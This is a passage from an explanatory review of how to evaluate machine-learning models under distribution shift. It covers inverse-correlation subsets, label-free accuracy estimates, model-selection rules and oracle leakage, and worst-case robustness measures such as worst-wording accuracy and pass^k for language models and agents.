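| B | 80% | 6 right | 4 right | 2 right |
| C | 90% | 7 right | 6 right | 1 right |

Over all ten images, accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy, from 50% to 70%. On the last three it falls, from 100% to 33%. With thousands of images, nobody can find such a subset by eye, so the method uses an optimiser:

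1. Train many varied models on the original data. The researchers used between 710 and 4,200 per dataset, with different architectures, pretraining and hyperparameters.
2. Measure each model's in-distribution accuracy and apply the probit transform.
3. Run every model on every image from the new source and record the results in a matrix Z, where Z_ij is 1 if model i is right on image j and 0 otherwise.
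4. Give each image a weight s_j between 0 and 1. Model i's accuracy on the weighted selection is Σ_j Z_ij s_j / Σ_j s_j.
5. Choose a subset size S and adjust the weights to minimise

   correlation(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the selection) + λ(S − Σ_j s_j)².

The first term minimizes the correlation, and the second keeps the selection close to the chosen size. Step 6 measures the correlation on the selected images with models that were not used to choose them.

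The last step matters because an optimiser with thousands of weights could otherwise choose a subset that exploits the accidental mistakes of particular models. That subset would not show a negative correlation for models left out of the optimisation.

For the Terra Incognita wildlife photographs, the correlation across models was 0.89 on all images from the new location and −0.77 on about 1,000 selected images (16% of the total). For each dataset, the next table gives the largest subset listed by the researchers that has a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

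| Dataset | New source | Images or texts | Largest inverse subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | A hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | Other identity groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | LabelMe | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | A camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
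| PACS | Sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The chest X-ray task was to decide whether an image shows any abnormality. The correlation was 0.86 on the full set and −0.60 on the 55,000 selected images.

### Controls

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested several simpler explanations for such subsets. Random subsets of the same sizes kept the strong positive correlation, so small samples alone don't produce the effect. The images that most models got wrong gave a correlation near zero, since good and bad models have little room to differ on images that nearly all of them get wrong. OODSelect is therefore not merely collecting hard images. Selecting the images least similar to the training data, as measured by CLIP features, also often gave a positive correlation.

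Models of the same family might share mistakes, which would make testing on separate models less independent than it looks. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment using some families, such as ResNets, only for selection and others, such as vision transformers, only for testing. The negative correlation became weaker but did not disappear. It also remained when they used rank correlations, which a few unusual models can't distort.

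When the researchers tested vision-language models without training them on the tasks, they found the opposite result. The models' accuracy on the selected images rose with their in-distribution accuracy, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against taking this as proof of robustness. These models had not learned from the training source, so the selected and in-distribution images were equally new to them, or equally familiar if the public datasets were in their pretraining data.

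The result helps rule out wrong labels as the explanation for the inverse correlation. If the selected images were mislabelled, better models of any kind should score lower on them, because correctly identifying the object would count as an error. The vision-language models did not follow that pattern, which suggests that the correlation comes from what the other models learned from their training source.

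### Objections to the selected subsets

One objection is that OODSelect searches for the effect it then reports. Using separate test models only partly addresses this, because it shows that the selected images have a stable property, but the final correlation still uses the images the optimiser chose. Nobody has shown that new X-rays of the same kind would behave in the same way, and testing this would first require defining that kind.

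Descriptions of the selected subsets are limited so far. In Terra Incognita, the selected photographs include partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while the excluded ones show animals centred in the frame in daylight. Among the chest X-rays, one category of pleural disease appears in 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set, a real difference but hardly enough to define a group. The researchers also had language models describe the subsets, but the descriptions were inconsistent, and one description of the everyday photographs in VLCS was "x-ray or radiographic". The researchers argue that networks may rely on features that people can't see or name, which is possible but makes the claim harder to test.

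A second difficulty is that a correlation doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost. The selected X-rays are 77% of the set, yet accuracy on the whole set still rises with in-distribution accuracy, so the gains on the other 23% must outweigh the losses. If the best models beat the weakest by 20 points on that 23%, they gain 0.23 × 20 = 4.6 points of overall accuracy and can be at most 4.6 / 0.77, or about 6, points worse on the selected X-rays. The loss could also be far smaller and still give a correlation of −0.60. A developer would need the accuracies themselves to judge whether the loss justifies giving up a model that is better overall.

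An inverse subset could also arise if models differ in how readily they give one answer. If the models with higher in-distribution accuracy answered "abnormal" more often, for example, they would do better on abnormal X-rays and worse on normal ones, and a search could select the normal ones. Normal images made up 39% of the subset and 38% of the images overall, so that didn't happen here.

A more basic reply is that a correlation which holds in aggregate isn't spurious, so a model is right to use a cue that improves its overall accuracy on the new source. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues answer that datasets from the same society share its biases. An association between occupation and gender, for example, may appear in both the training and the test data. Relying on it then looks harmless on average, even though it causes errors for the people who don't fit it.

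As with the backgrounds in Waterbirds, the answer depends on where people will use the model. Accuracy on a selected subset matters to someone whose images may mostly resemble those in it, such as photographs from a night-time camera, but nobody knows whether most of these subsets have such a user. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues have made their claim more cautious. They wrote in one version of their abstract that the positive correlation "is often" a product of aggregation, and in the conference version that it "can be".

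### Estimates without labels

Where the line does hold, it offers a way to estimate accuracy on a new source before anyone has labelled its data. The method in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) replaces accuracy with agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer. Agreement needs no labels. When accuracy follows a line, agreement between pairs of models tends to follow a line with nearly the same slope and offset, which gives this procedure:

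1. Run several models on unlabelled inputs from both sources and compute the agreement for each pair.
2. Apply the probit transform and fit a line to the agreements.
3. Insert a model's in-distribution accuracy into that line to estimate its accuracy on the new source.

Suppose one pair of models agrees on 70% of the original images and 57.5% of the new ones, and another pair agrees on 90% and 81.6%. The line through these points has a slope of 0.94 and an offset of −0.305, the same as the ImageNetV2 line above. A model that is 76% accurate on the original images should therefore be about 64% accurate on the new ones.

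The estimate fails when models make the same mistakes. Two copies of a rule that classifies Waterbirds images by background agree on every image, so the estimate would show no change in accuracy, even though accuracy falls from 95% to 50% on the balanced test set. Real networks agree less often, but reliance on a shared cue still inflates their agreement.

*ODP Bench* (2025) compares nine ways of predicting out-of-distribution performance without labels, including agreement. It scores each method by the rank correlation between predicted and true performance. Most did well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts, where labels are most expensive to collect. Other methods train a separate error model to predict where the classifier will be wrong. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) warns that the resulting rankings are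 only as reliable as the error model, which may miss some kinds of failure, especially when the data are highly imbalanced.

Testing the model on a small labelled sample from the new source avoids these assumptions. If the model scores 70% on 400 randomly chosen images, the standard error is 2.3 points, so the tester knows its accuracy on that source to within about 4.5 points, whether or not the model follows a linear trend between ordinary and out-of-distribution accuracy.

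## Selecting a model by its worst-group or out-of-distribution score

A sample of 400 labelled images from a new source is enough to measure one model's accuracy on that source to within a few percentage points. If a developer uses the same sample to choose among many models, the winner's score tends to be too high. Suppose 20 versions of a network all have a true accuracy of 70%. The standard error of each score is 2.3 points, and the highest of 20 independent scores averages 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the winner would score about 74%. The bias is smaller in practice because the versions classify the same images and share many mistakes, but the developer still needs fresh data to measure the winner's accuracy.

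Reporting worst-group accuracy requires group labels only on the test set, but selecting a model by it also requires them on the validation set, with enough examples of the rarest group. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land only because its creators balanced the backgrounds. With the training set's proportions it would have 14, so a single photograph would change the group's accuracy by seven points.

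Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared training methods using little data and validation images with the same strong spurious correlation as the training images. The shortage of minority examples made model selection and tuning unreliable. Delzer and Bender argue that researchers who introduce such methods often overestimate the methods' practical robustness because they tune them on validation data with plenty of minority examples.

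### Selection rules and the labels they need

| Choose the model with the highest | Labels needed for validation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Classes | Rare groups hardly affect the choice |
| Worst-class accuracy | Classes | Misses failures in one part of a class |
| Worst-group accuracy | Classes and groups | Noisy when the rarest group is small |
| Accuracy on held-out training domains | Classes and domains | Needs an extra training run for each domain |
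| Accuracy on the test domain | Classes, for data from the test domain | Uses data that a developer normally lacks |

Researchers call the last rule an oracle. They use it to estimate how much accuracy a better selection rule could gain, but its scores don't predict the accuracy a user would get. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising activities from sensor data, warns that oracle selection leaks information about the test domain and can make results too optimistic.

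### The cost of selecting by average accuracy

Yang and colleagues measured how much worst-group accuracy several selection rules lose when nobody has group labels. For many training methods, they recorded the validation scores throughout training and found where each rule would have stopped. They then compared the test worst-group accuracy at that point with the result of an oracle that selects the best worst-group accuracy. The table gives the difference in percentage points, averaged over six datasets and for three of them separately.

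| Stop at the highest | Six datasets | CelebA | CheXpert | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | −1.8 | −5.0 | −0.4 | −1.5 |
| Balanced accuracy | −2.7 | −4.4 | −1.3 | −1.7 |
| Worst-class F1 | −5.1 | −13.4 | −5.4 | −1.8 |
| AUROC | −8.4 | −12.2 | −10.4 | −3.2 |
| Overall accuracy | −15.0 | −18.6 | −30.9 | −1.9 |

When one class is much more common, a network can raise its overall accuracy by predicting that class more often, which lowers its accuracy on the rare class. Worst-class accuracy falls when this happens, so a developer who selects by it is less likely to choose such a network, and doesn't need group labels. The choice of selection rule matters much less on MetaShift, where even the smallest group makes up 8.6% of the training images.

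Worst-class accuracy can't replace group labels on every dataset. On Waterbirds, which is not among the six datasets, the imaginary classifier that looks only at the background has a worst-class accuracy of 95% when the images have the training set's proportions. A developer selecting models by worst-class accuracy on such images would probably choose it.

Balanced validation data can hide the need for group labels in model selection. Jo and colleagues ran a version of their method, POTER, that used no group labels and selected by average validation accuracy. It reached 89.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, only 1.6 points below the standard version. But the backgrounds in that validation set are balanced, so a network that relies on background gets a low average accuracy, and building the set required background labels. Jo and colleagues limit their claim to cases where the validation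 data are representative of the test data.

### DomainBed's comparison with ERM

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed because papers on new sources often didn't explain how the researchers had chosen their hyperparameters, which left open the possibility that they had used the test data. They compared ERM with eight specialised methods, giving each method 20 random hyperparameter settings for every test domain and choosing among them by three rules:

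- **Training-domain validation** pools held-back examples from all training domains and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. This makes sense if the test domain resembles the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains with each training domain left out in turn, averages the accuracies on the omitted domains, and retrains the best setting on all of them. This makes sense if the training and test domains are like random draws from one population of domains.
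- **Oracle selection** uses held-back examples from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed one look per setting, 20 in all, and did not let the oracle choose when to stop training.

| Selection rule | ERM | Best specialised method | Worst specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | CORAL, 67.2% | Group DRO, 65.5% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | MMD, 64.7% | C-DANN, 61.1% |
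| Oracle | 68.9% | MMD, 69.4% | DANN, 68.2% |

Averaged over seven datasets, no method beat ERM by more than a point under any of the rules. That includes CORAL, MMD, DANN and C-DANN, which all try to make the network's features similar across domains. The ERM networks also beat the best earlier results the researchers had found, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning explain this, and say that the older methods might improve in the same way.

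Leave-one-domain-out validation gave lower accuracy than training-domain validation, although it seems to imitate real use more closely. Most of the gap comes from Colored MNIST, where the relation between image and label changes from one domain to the next. ERM's accuracy on Colored MNIST was 52.0% with training-domain validation and 34.2% with leave-one-domain-out validation. Without Colored MNIST, the two averages differ by 0.8 points.

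Results on Colored MNIST also show that a selection rule can hide a method's benefit. With training-domain validation, all nine methods scored between 51.5% and 52.0%. IRM favours features that work equally well in every domain. With the oracle, it reached 70.2%, compared with 58.5% for ERM. Training with IRM could produce a much better network, but a developer without test data had no way to identify it. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 1.8 points less than ERM even with the oracle.

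Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method for generalizing to new domains is incomplete until its creators say how to choose its hyperparameters. They also ask researchers to label oracle results as such and to limit how often oracle selection uses the test domain.

Some newer methods do better than the original eight. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists results on four of the DomainBed datasets with training-domain validation. With a ResNet-50, ERM averages 59.8%. SAGM, the best listed method with that network, averages 61.9% and beats ERM on all four datasets. ERM also averages 61.9% with a small vision transformer, so switching from the ResNet-50 to that network raises the average as much as switching from ERM to SAGM.

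### Better rules for new domains

Tests on phone sensor data suggest that better selection could help. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), researchers compared two ways of choosing among checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. Ordinary selection chose the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy on the training domains, while an oracle chose the one that did best on the test domain. When the researchers combined three kinds of technique for handling new domains, ordinary selection achieved about 53% of the oracle's gain over ERM in one test setting and 26% in another. For one network, the techniques lowered accuracy by 1.0 point with ordinary selection but raised it by 2.8 points with the oracle. Part of the oracle's advantage is luck, because it picks the highest of many test scores from the same run.

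Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tried to get some of this gain without test data. The rule starts from 64 hyperparameter settings and keeps the 16 with the highest accuracy in training-domain validation. For each of the 16, it leaves out each training domain in turn and computes

score = mean accuracy on the omitted domains − standard deviation across them.

It then selects the setting with the highest score. Subtracting the standard deviation favours settings that do about equally well on every omitted domain.

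Zaveri developed the rule on VLCS and OfficeHome while looking at the test results, then finalized it before training any models on Terra Incognita and SVIRO, a dataset of car-interior images. Across 14 test domains, with the two datasets weighted equally, balanced accuracy was 0.10 points higher with the rule than with training-domain validation (95% interval −0.69 to +0.96). The rule did better on five domains and worse on nine. Some of the differences were large, with a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location and a loss of 4.3 points in one car.

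The selected settings always scored better on the omitted training domains, because the rule picks the highest score, but this improvement did not reliably carry over to new domains. Three or nine training domains may be too few to show which settings work well on a new one, though the interval is also consistent with a small benefit. Zaveri had earlier tested a different rule, which combined the mean and the lowest accuracy. It required three training runs per setting instead of one, yet it reduced accuracy on product reviews by 0.34 points and had no clear effect on PACS.

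### Patient subpopulations

Hospital records usually include age and sex. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tested whether special training or model selection helps the worst group in such data. Their five tasks used three databases of health records, the largest with 212,140 patients, and included predicting death in hospital and readmission within 30 days. They defined groups by race and ethnicity, by sex and by age, one attribute at a time.

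They compared ordinary ERM on all patients with four alternatives: a separate model for each group, equal sampling of the groups, selection by the worst group's loss or AUC, and five versions of DRO. None consistently improved on ERM, whether overall, for the worst group or for each group. For predicting death in hospital, equal sampling did improve calibration for Black patients, and selecting by the worst group's AUC raised overall AUC by about 0.007 without raising the worst group's AUC. DRO over age groups made predictions worse, particularly for younger patients.

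The highest loss doesn't always indicate the worst model performance. In the largest database, 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 90 died in hospital, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 45. When deaths are rare, predicting survival is almost always right, so the average loss mostly followed the death rate. A method that targets the highest loss then concentrates on the group with the highest death rate, even if the model already does as well there as the data allow. Pfohl and colleagues also tried a version of DRO that corrects for these differences and one that compares AUCs, but neither gave a general improvement.

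Pfohl and colleagues' test could have missed small benefits. The database has 8,189 Black patients, of whom about 163 died, and only a quarter of the data went into the test set. The confidence interval for that group's AUC ran from 0.77 to 0.87. They also used broad groups, rather than groups chosen because a spurious correlation failed in them, so the result is weak evidence about groups such as waterbirds on land. They recommend collecting more data on the groups that need better predictions, or recording additional information about the patients.

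### Where special training methods help

In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, specialized methods raised worst-group accuracy considerably on some datasets. The next table shows their results when neither training nor validation used group labels. Group DRO therefore treated each class as a group, and last-layer retraining (DFR) balanced the classes. Yang and colleagues selected models for both methods by worst-class accuracy.

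| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 74.7% | 75.8% |
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 73.1% | 89.0% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 68.3% | 73.7% |
| CXRMultisite | 50.1% | 59.2% | 60.8% |
| Average of the other eight | 62.5% | 62.3% | 62.0% |
| Average of all twelve | 59.9% | 64.5% | 66.2% |

The gains come entirely from four datasets. On the other eight, both methods score slightly lower than ERM on average, so a developer can't expect the 12-dataset average gain on a typical new dataset.

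Yang and colleagues also tested which part of the network benefits from rebalancing. Rebalancing only the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlations and 11.9 points on those dominated by class imbalance. It did not raise accuracy under attribute imbalance, and it lowered accuracy by 0.4 points when the test set contained groups missing from training. Rebalancing the earlier layers instead raised accuracy by 1.1 points under attribute imbalance and slightly lowered it in the other three cases.

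This fits with the weak results elsewhere. DomainBed's test domains are deliberately left out of training, and rebalancing does not help in that case. The hospital groups differed in size and death rate, but the researchers did not build in a strong link between group and outcome that would fail at test time.

The large gain on Waterbirds depends on where the balanced data come from. Wang and colleagues retrained the last layer of one network on group-balanced data, taken from either the training set or the validation set. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.8% with training images and 92.5% with validation images. On CelebA, the figures were 87.6% and 89.4%. The smallest training group has 56 images in Waterbirds and 1,387 in CelebA. A network that has already memorised 56 images probably gains little from seeing them again, whereas the validation set supplies new ones.

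### Selection with fewer group labels

Garg and colleagues select models without any group labels. Their network sorts images into easy and hard branches, and they use these branches as substitute groups. They assign each validation image to the branch that the network predicts for it, compute the accuracy in each branch, and call the lowest figure the pseudo-worst-group accuracy. They tune hyperparameters with it and also use it to decide how many times to split the branches. Another round of splitting is acceptable only if the new score is at least

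p − 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the best score so far and n is the number of images in the worst branch. With p = 82% and n = 100, the score may fall by up to 7.5 points before they stop. The allowance prevents them from rejecting a deeper tree because of sampling error.

Garg and colleagues checked the score by comparing its ranking of training checkpoints with the ranking by true worst-group accuracy on held-out data. The rank correlation was 0.92 on CelebA, 0.90 on coloured digits, 0.87 on Waterbirds and 0.71 on skin lesions. It was only 0.43 on UMNIST, where the task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 and the training set contains few eights. ERM already gets most eights right, so some go to the easy branch, and the hard branch no longer corresponds to the rare group.

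The pseudo-score is useful for ranking models but not as an estimate of worst-group accuracy. On CelebA it averaged 70% on the validation set, while true worst-group accuracy on the test set was 86%. All images in a branch have the same predicted class, so accuracy in the branch is a form of precision, which can fall while worst-group accuracy rises.

Wang and colleagues use group labels only on the validation data. Their method, ProME, is meant for developers who plan to retrain a network's last layer, because a checkpoint's accuracy before retraining may be a poor guide to the accuracy of the network that goes into use. In what they call repair-aware selection, they save several checkpoints during training, retrain the last layer of each on group-balanced validation data, and then choose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy.

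On Waterbirds, four versions of the method differed by 12.2 points before retraining and by 1.3 points afterwards. On CelebA, retraining a single saved checkpoint gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.9%, while choosing among several retrained checkpoints gave 89.3% or 89.9%, depending on which ones were in the pool. Wang and colleagues use the same validation images to retrain the last layer and to rank the results, which likely inflates the validation scores but does not inflate the test scores.

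### A ranking-based score for unseen groups

When the test groups are new, such as reviewers who wrote none of the training reviews, the worst validation group may have little in common with the worst test group. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, therefore base selection on several bad groups. They borrow discounted cumulative gain, a score for search engines that gives the top results the most weight. They sort the validation groups from highest to lowest loss and compute

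DCG@k = Σᵢ loss₍ᵢ₎ / log₂(i + 1), for i = 1 to k.

The ranking score DCG@3 adds up the error rates on the three worst groups, with a weight of 1 for the worst, 0.63 for the next and 0.5 for the third. Lower totals are better. Suppose these error rates are 40%, 10% and 10% for model A and 38%, 36% and 35% for model B. B has the higher worst-group accuracy, but A has the better DCG@3, at 51.3 compared with 78.2 for B. When there are thousands of groups, Liu and colleagues use percentiles instead of single groups, starting from the worst group.

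They tested the score on three sets of reviews, with different reviewers for training, validation and testing. They trained 16 models with JTT, ranked them by each validation score and compared each ranking with the models' ranking by worst-group accuracy on the test set. The table converts their distances between rankings into approximate rank correlations.

| Validation score | Amazon | IMDB | Yelp |
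|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | −0.07 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Average accuracy | −0.07 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 10th-percentile accuracy | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| DCG, worst 10 percentiles | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| DCG, worst 50 percentiles | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

On the Amazon reviews, choosing a model by validation worst-group accuracy was no better than choosing at random. Each reviewer supplied only 75 reviews, so the lowest of the 1,334 per-reviewer accuracies is largely a matter of chance. Six of the 16 models also tied on worst-group accuracy, whereas DCG scores rarely tie because they combine many groups.

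DCG's advantage is clear only on Amazon, and 16 models trained with one method are a small sample. The best cutoff k differed between datasets, and Liu and colleagues offer no rule for choosing it in advance. The score still requires group labels, which are already recorded when the groups are reviewers but have to be added for most image attributes.

### Fair comparisons between methods

Each method in a comparison should have the same tuning budget. If random differences between settings have a standard deviation of one point, the best of five settings averages 1.2 points above the mean and the best of 20 averages 1.9. A method tried with 20 settings would therefore seem 0.7 points better, on average, than an equally good method tried with five. Methods given the same number of settings can still use different amounts of compute, as with Zaveri's earlier rule, which trained three models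 per setting.

Methods being compared should also have equal access to group labels, including for model selection. According to Park and colleagues, all the methods in their comparison, even those that train without group labels, used them to choose the final checkpoint. Wang and colleagues sort published results by access to group labels. The figures below are worst-group accuracies averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments.

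| Use of group labels | Best listed method | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | XRM with group DRO | 83.1% |
| Validation, for selection only | CnC | 82.1% |
| Validation, for selection and retraining | ProME | 87.0% |
| Training and validation selection | Group DRO | 83.4% |

Methods that use more group labels don't always have higher accuracy in this list, partly because the figures come from papers with different protocols. XRM, which infers the groups from disagreements between two networks, uses no group labels but does better than the listed methods that use them only for model selection.

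Experiments need several random seeds, but it also matters which steps are repeated with each seed. Yang and colleagues repeated only the training, which measures variation between runs but not luck in the hyperparameter search. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the search as well. More seeds don't make up for a small number of test domains, as Zaveri points out, so five runs on each of 14 domains don't amount to 70 independent tests.

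Researchers should use the test set only once, after settling the model, the selection rule and everything else. If Zaveri had tried ten rules on the final 14 domains and reported the best result, it would have been too optimistic, even if each rule had used only training domains to choose its settings. Zaveri later compared more rules on those domains but reported that comparison separately as exploratory.

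## Applying the measures to language models and agents

The earlier measures still apply to general-purpose language models, with some changes. These models write free text, whereas a bird classifier chooses between two labels. The classifier's developers know which photographs it trained on, but a language model learns from a vast body of writing that its developer often keeps secret. Users can also word the same question in many ways, and the model may answer the same wording differently each time. Categories therefore become languages, dialects, subjects or types of task, and noise becomes misspelling and rewording. The worst case can be the lowest result across different wordings of a question or repeated attempts at a task.

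Free text makes even ordinary accuracy harder to measure. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models from 2024 and early 2025 the same questions in 12 templates, which varied the instructions and the layout of the answer options. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates when a program compared the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when a second language model compared Gemma-2's answers with the key. Most of the apparent sensitivity to the template therefore came from the scoring.

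### Languages and types of task

Scoring errors can also make one language look much worse than the others. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) examined MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems in English and ten translations. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of them in English and only 80.0% in French. About ten points of the gap came from the scoring program misreading French number formats, such as 2.000 for two thousand. Correcting faulty questions added another 8.4 points. One German translation, for example, had turned "every second glass" into "each additional glass". The table shows the effect of both corrections on four models from 2025.

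| Model | Lowest language, original | Lowest language, corrected | English, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | French, 80.0% | French and Swahili, 98.4% | 99.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | French, 88.4% | Thai, 98.0% | 99.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Bengali, 45.2% | Bengali, 91.2% | 100.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Swahili, 75.6% | Swahili, 81.2% | 99.6% |

GPT-OSS-20B's 18-point gap between English and Swahili remains after the corrections. The corrected scores may be somewhat too high, because Peter and colleagues looked for faults mainly in questions that most strong models had failed, and retranslated or reworded them until models could solve them. They would therefore have found few errors that had raised scores.

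Gaps are larger in languages with little written material. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports 98.9% accuracy for Gemma 4 31B in the languages with the most data. The largest model of every family scored between 60% and 69% in the languages with the least data, where guessing gives 50%. These are averages over groups of languages, so accuracy in the worst single language may be lower. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), the best open models scored above 88 for translation quality in well-resourced languages and below 50 in poorly resourced ones.

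In the multilingual test in *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026), GPT-5.4 was best at translation and Claude Opus 4.6 was best at writing correct code. A worst-language score therefore applies only to the task tested. It can also hide a failure on a dialect, just as the accuracy for a class can hide a failure on a subclass.

For agents, which act by calling software tools, the natural categories are types of work. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 office and customer-service tasks, with 20 attempts at each. An attempt counts as a success only if the agent leaves the database in exactly the required state, and 30 of the tasks also set conditions for the final reply. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, 66.5%, but only 50.0% on travel bookings, its worst domain. GPT-5.6-sol averaged 61.9% and had the highest worst-domain score,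 57.5%. The 7.5-point difference between the two models' worst-domain scores has a standard error of about six points, so roughly 100 tasks per domain are too few to establish which model performs better in its worst domain.

### Misspelling and rewording

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions of six multiple-choice tests without changing the answers. It grouped the alterations by type and recorded the largest drop in accuracy within each group. For changes to individual words, such as typos and extra spaces, the drop averaged 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5. For paraphrases, it averaged 0.4 and 5.7 points, respectively. Both models date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so newer models in normal use may do better. In human and automatic checks, 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the information needed to answer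 them. However, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, so their language may be tidier than that of hurried users.

Research on typos mostly covers English. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) points out that people typing in Japanese make errors specific to their input software, which English tests don't include.

A stable average can hide many changed answers. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), rewording the questions had no detectable effect on the accuracy of four models that interpret pathology slides, but it changed 8% to 23% of the answers. To measure such instability, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of correctness in two. If a model answers question i correctly in a share pᵢ of wordings, then

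total variance = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

A question the model gets right in 90% of wordings adds 0.09 to the sum used to calculate the last term, while one it always or never gets right adds nothing. Brittleness is the last term divided by the total. It was above 25% for the two commercial models and about 50% for most of the open-weight ones. The researchers ran each wording only once, so random variation between runs inflates these figures.

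### The worst wording of each question

There are two ways to take the worst case over wordings, and they can give very different results. Let c_ij be 1 if the model answers question i correctly in wording j, and 0 otherwise. For N questions,

worst-template accuracy = min over j of (1/N) Σᵢ c_ij

worst-prompt accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ min over j of c_ij.

Suppose each question has ten wordings, the model fails each question in exactly one of them, and the failures are spread evenly across the ten. Worst-template accuracy, which is the accuracy on the wording with the lowest score, is 90%. Worst-prompt accuracy, which is the share of questions that users can ask in any of the tested wordings and still get a right answer, is zero. A company that puts every request into one fixed template needs worst-template accuracy.

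The result of Hua and colleagues is less reassuring when judged by worst-prompt accuracy than by average accuracy. Average accuracy hardly changed between their templates, but when people checked a sample of the answers, only 73% of questions were answered correctly in all 12 templates or incorrectly in all 12. Worst-prompt accuracy would count the other 27% as failures, because each was answered incorrectly in at least one template.

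Results from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an early finding of a 76-point difference between equivalent prompt formats. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each user request and corrected them by hand. A version of GPT-4 then judged each model's responses against its own. Llama-2-70B-chat had a win rate of 32.2% on the original requests, 9.4% on the worst wording of each and 54.9% on the best. Models rarely shared a worst wording.

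*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to 500 problems from each of three tests, with about 20 rewordings per problem. It covered eight open-weight models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models. The table gives the results for GPT-OSS-20B, which had the highest average accuracy of the eight on the original wording.

| Test | Worst wording | Original wording | Best wording |
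|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 38.0% | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| MMLU, questions on many subjects | 23.4% | 81.2% | 97.0% |
| MATH-Hard, harder maths | 16.2% | 61.8% | 93.6% |

The worst-wording figures depend on how many rewordings the tester tries. A single rewording revealed 30% of the problems on which correctness changed, while five revealed 74% and ten revealed 93%. A worst-wording score therefore means little unless readers know how many wordings were tried. The figures also depend on the kind of rewording. Breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions turned 48.9% of correct answers into wrong ones, while adding white space did so for 11.7%.

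Faulty rewordings are a more serious concern. A language model checked that each rewording kept the original answer, and no person checked the results. If 3% of rewordings wrongly passed, a problem with 20 rewordings would have a 46% chance (1 − 0.97²⁰) of having at least one faulty version, and one wrong answer is enough to lower the worst-wording score. In one published example, Phi-4 replied that it lacked the information to add up the thickness of four books. The printed part of that rewording contains only questions, with no measurements, so Phi-4 may have been right. When Thakur and colleagues used other models to write, check and mark the rewordings, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 45.9% to as low as 34.0%, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

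Thakur and colleagues also report that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, while weak ones often gain more than they lose. Much of this difference follows from the models' starting accuracy, since a model that starts at 95% can gain at most five percentage points.

### Requiring every attempt to succeed

An agent that handles a refund correctly today may get the same request wrong tomorrow. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, introduced a score for this called pass^k. It is the probability that k independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks:

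pass^k = average over tasks of pₜᵏ,

where pₜ is the agent's chance of success on task t. The older score pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Two invented agents with the same average show the difference at k = 8.

| Agent | Average | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task 90% of the time | 90% | 0.9⁸ = 43% | almost 100% |
| Always solves 90% of tasks, never the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

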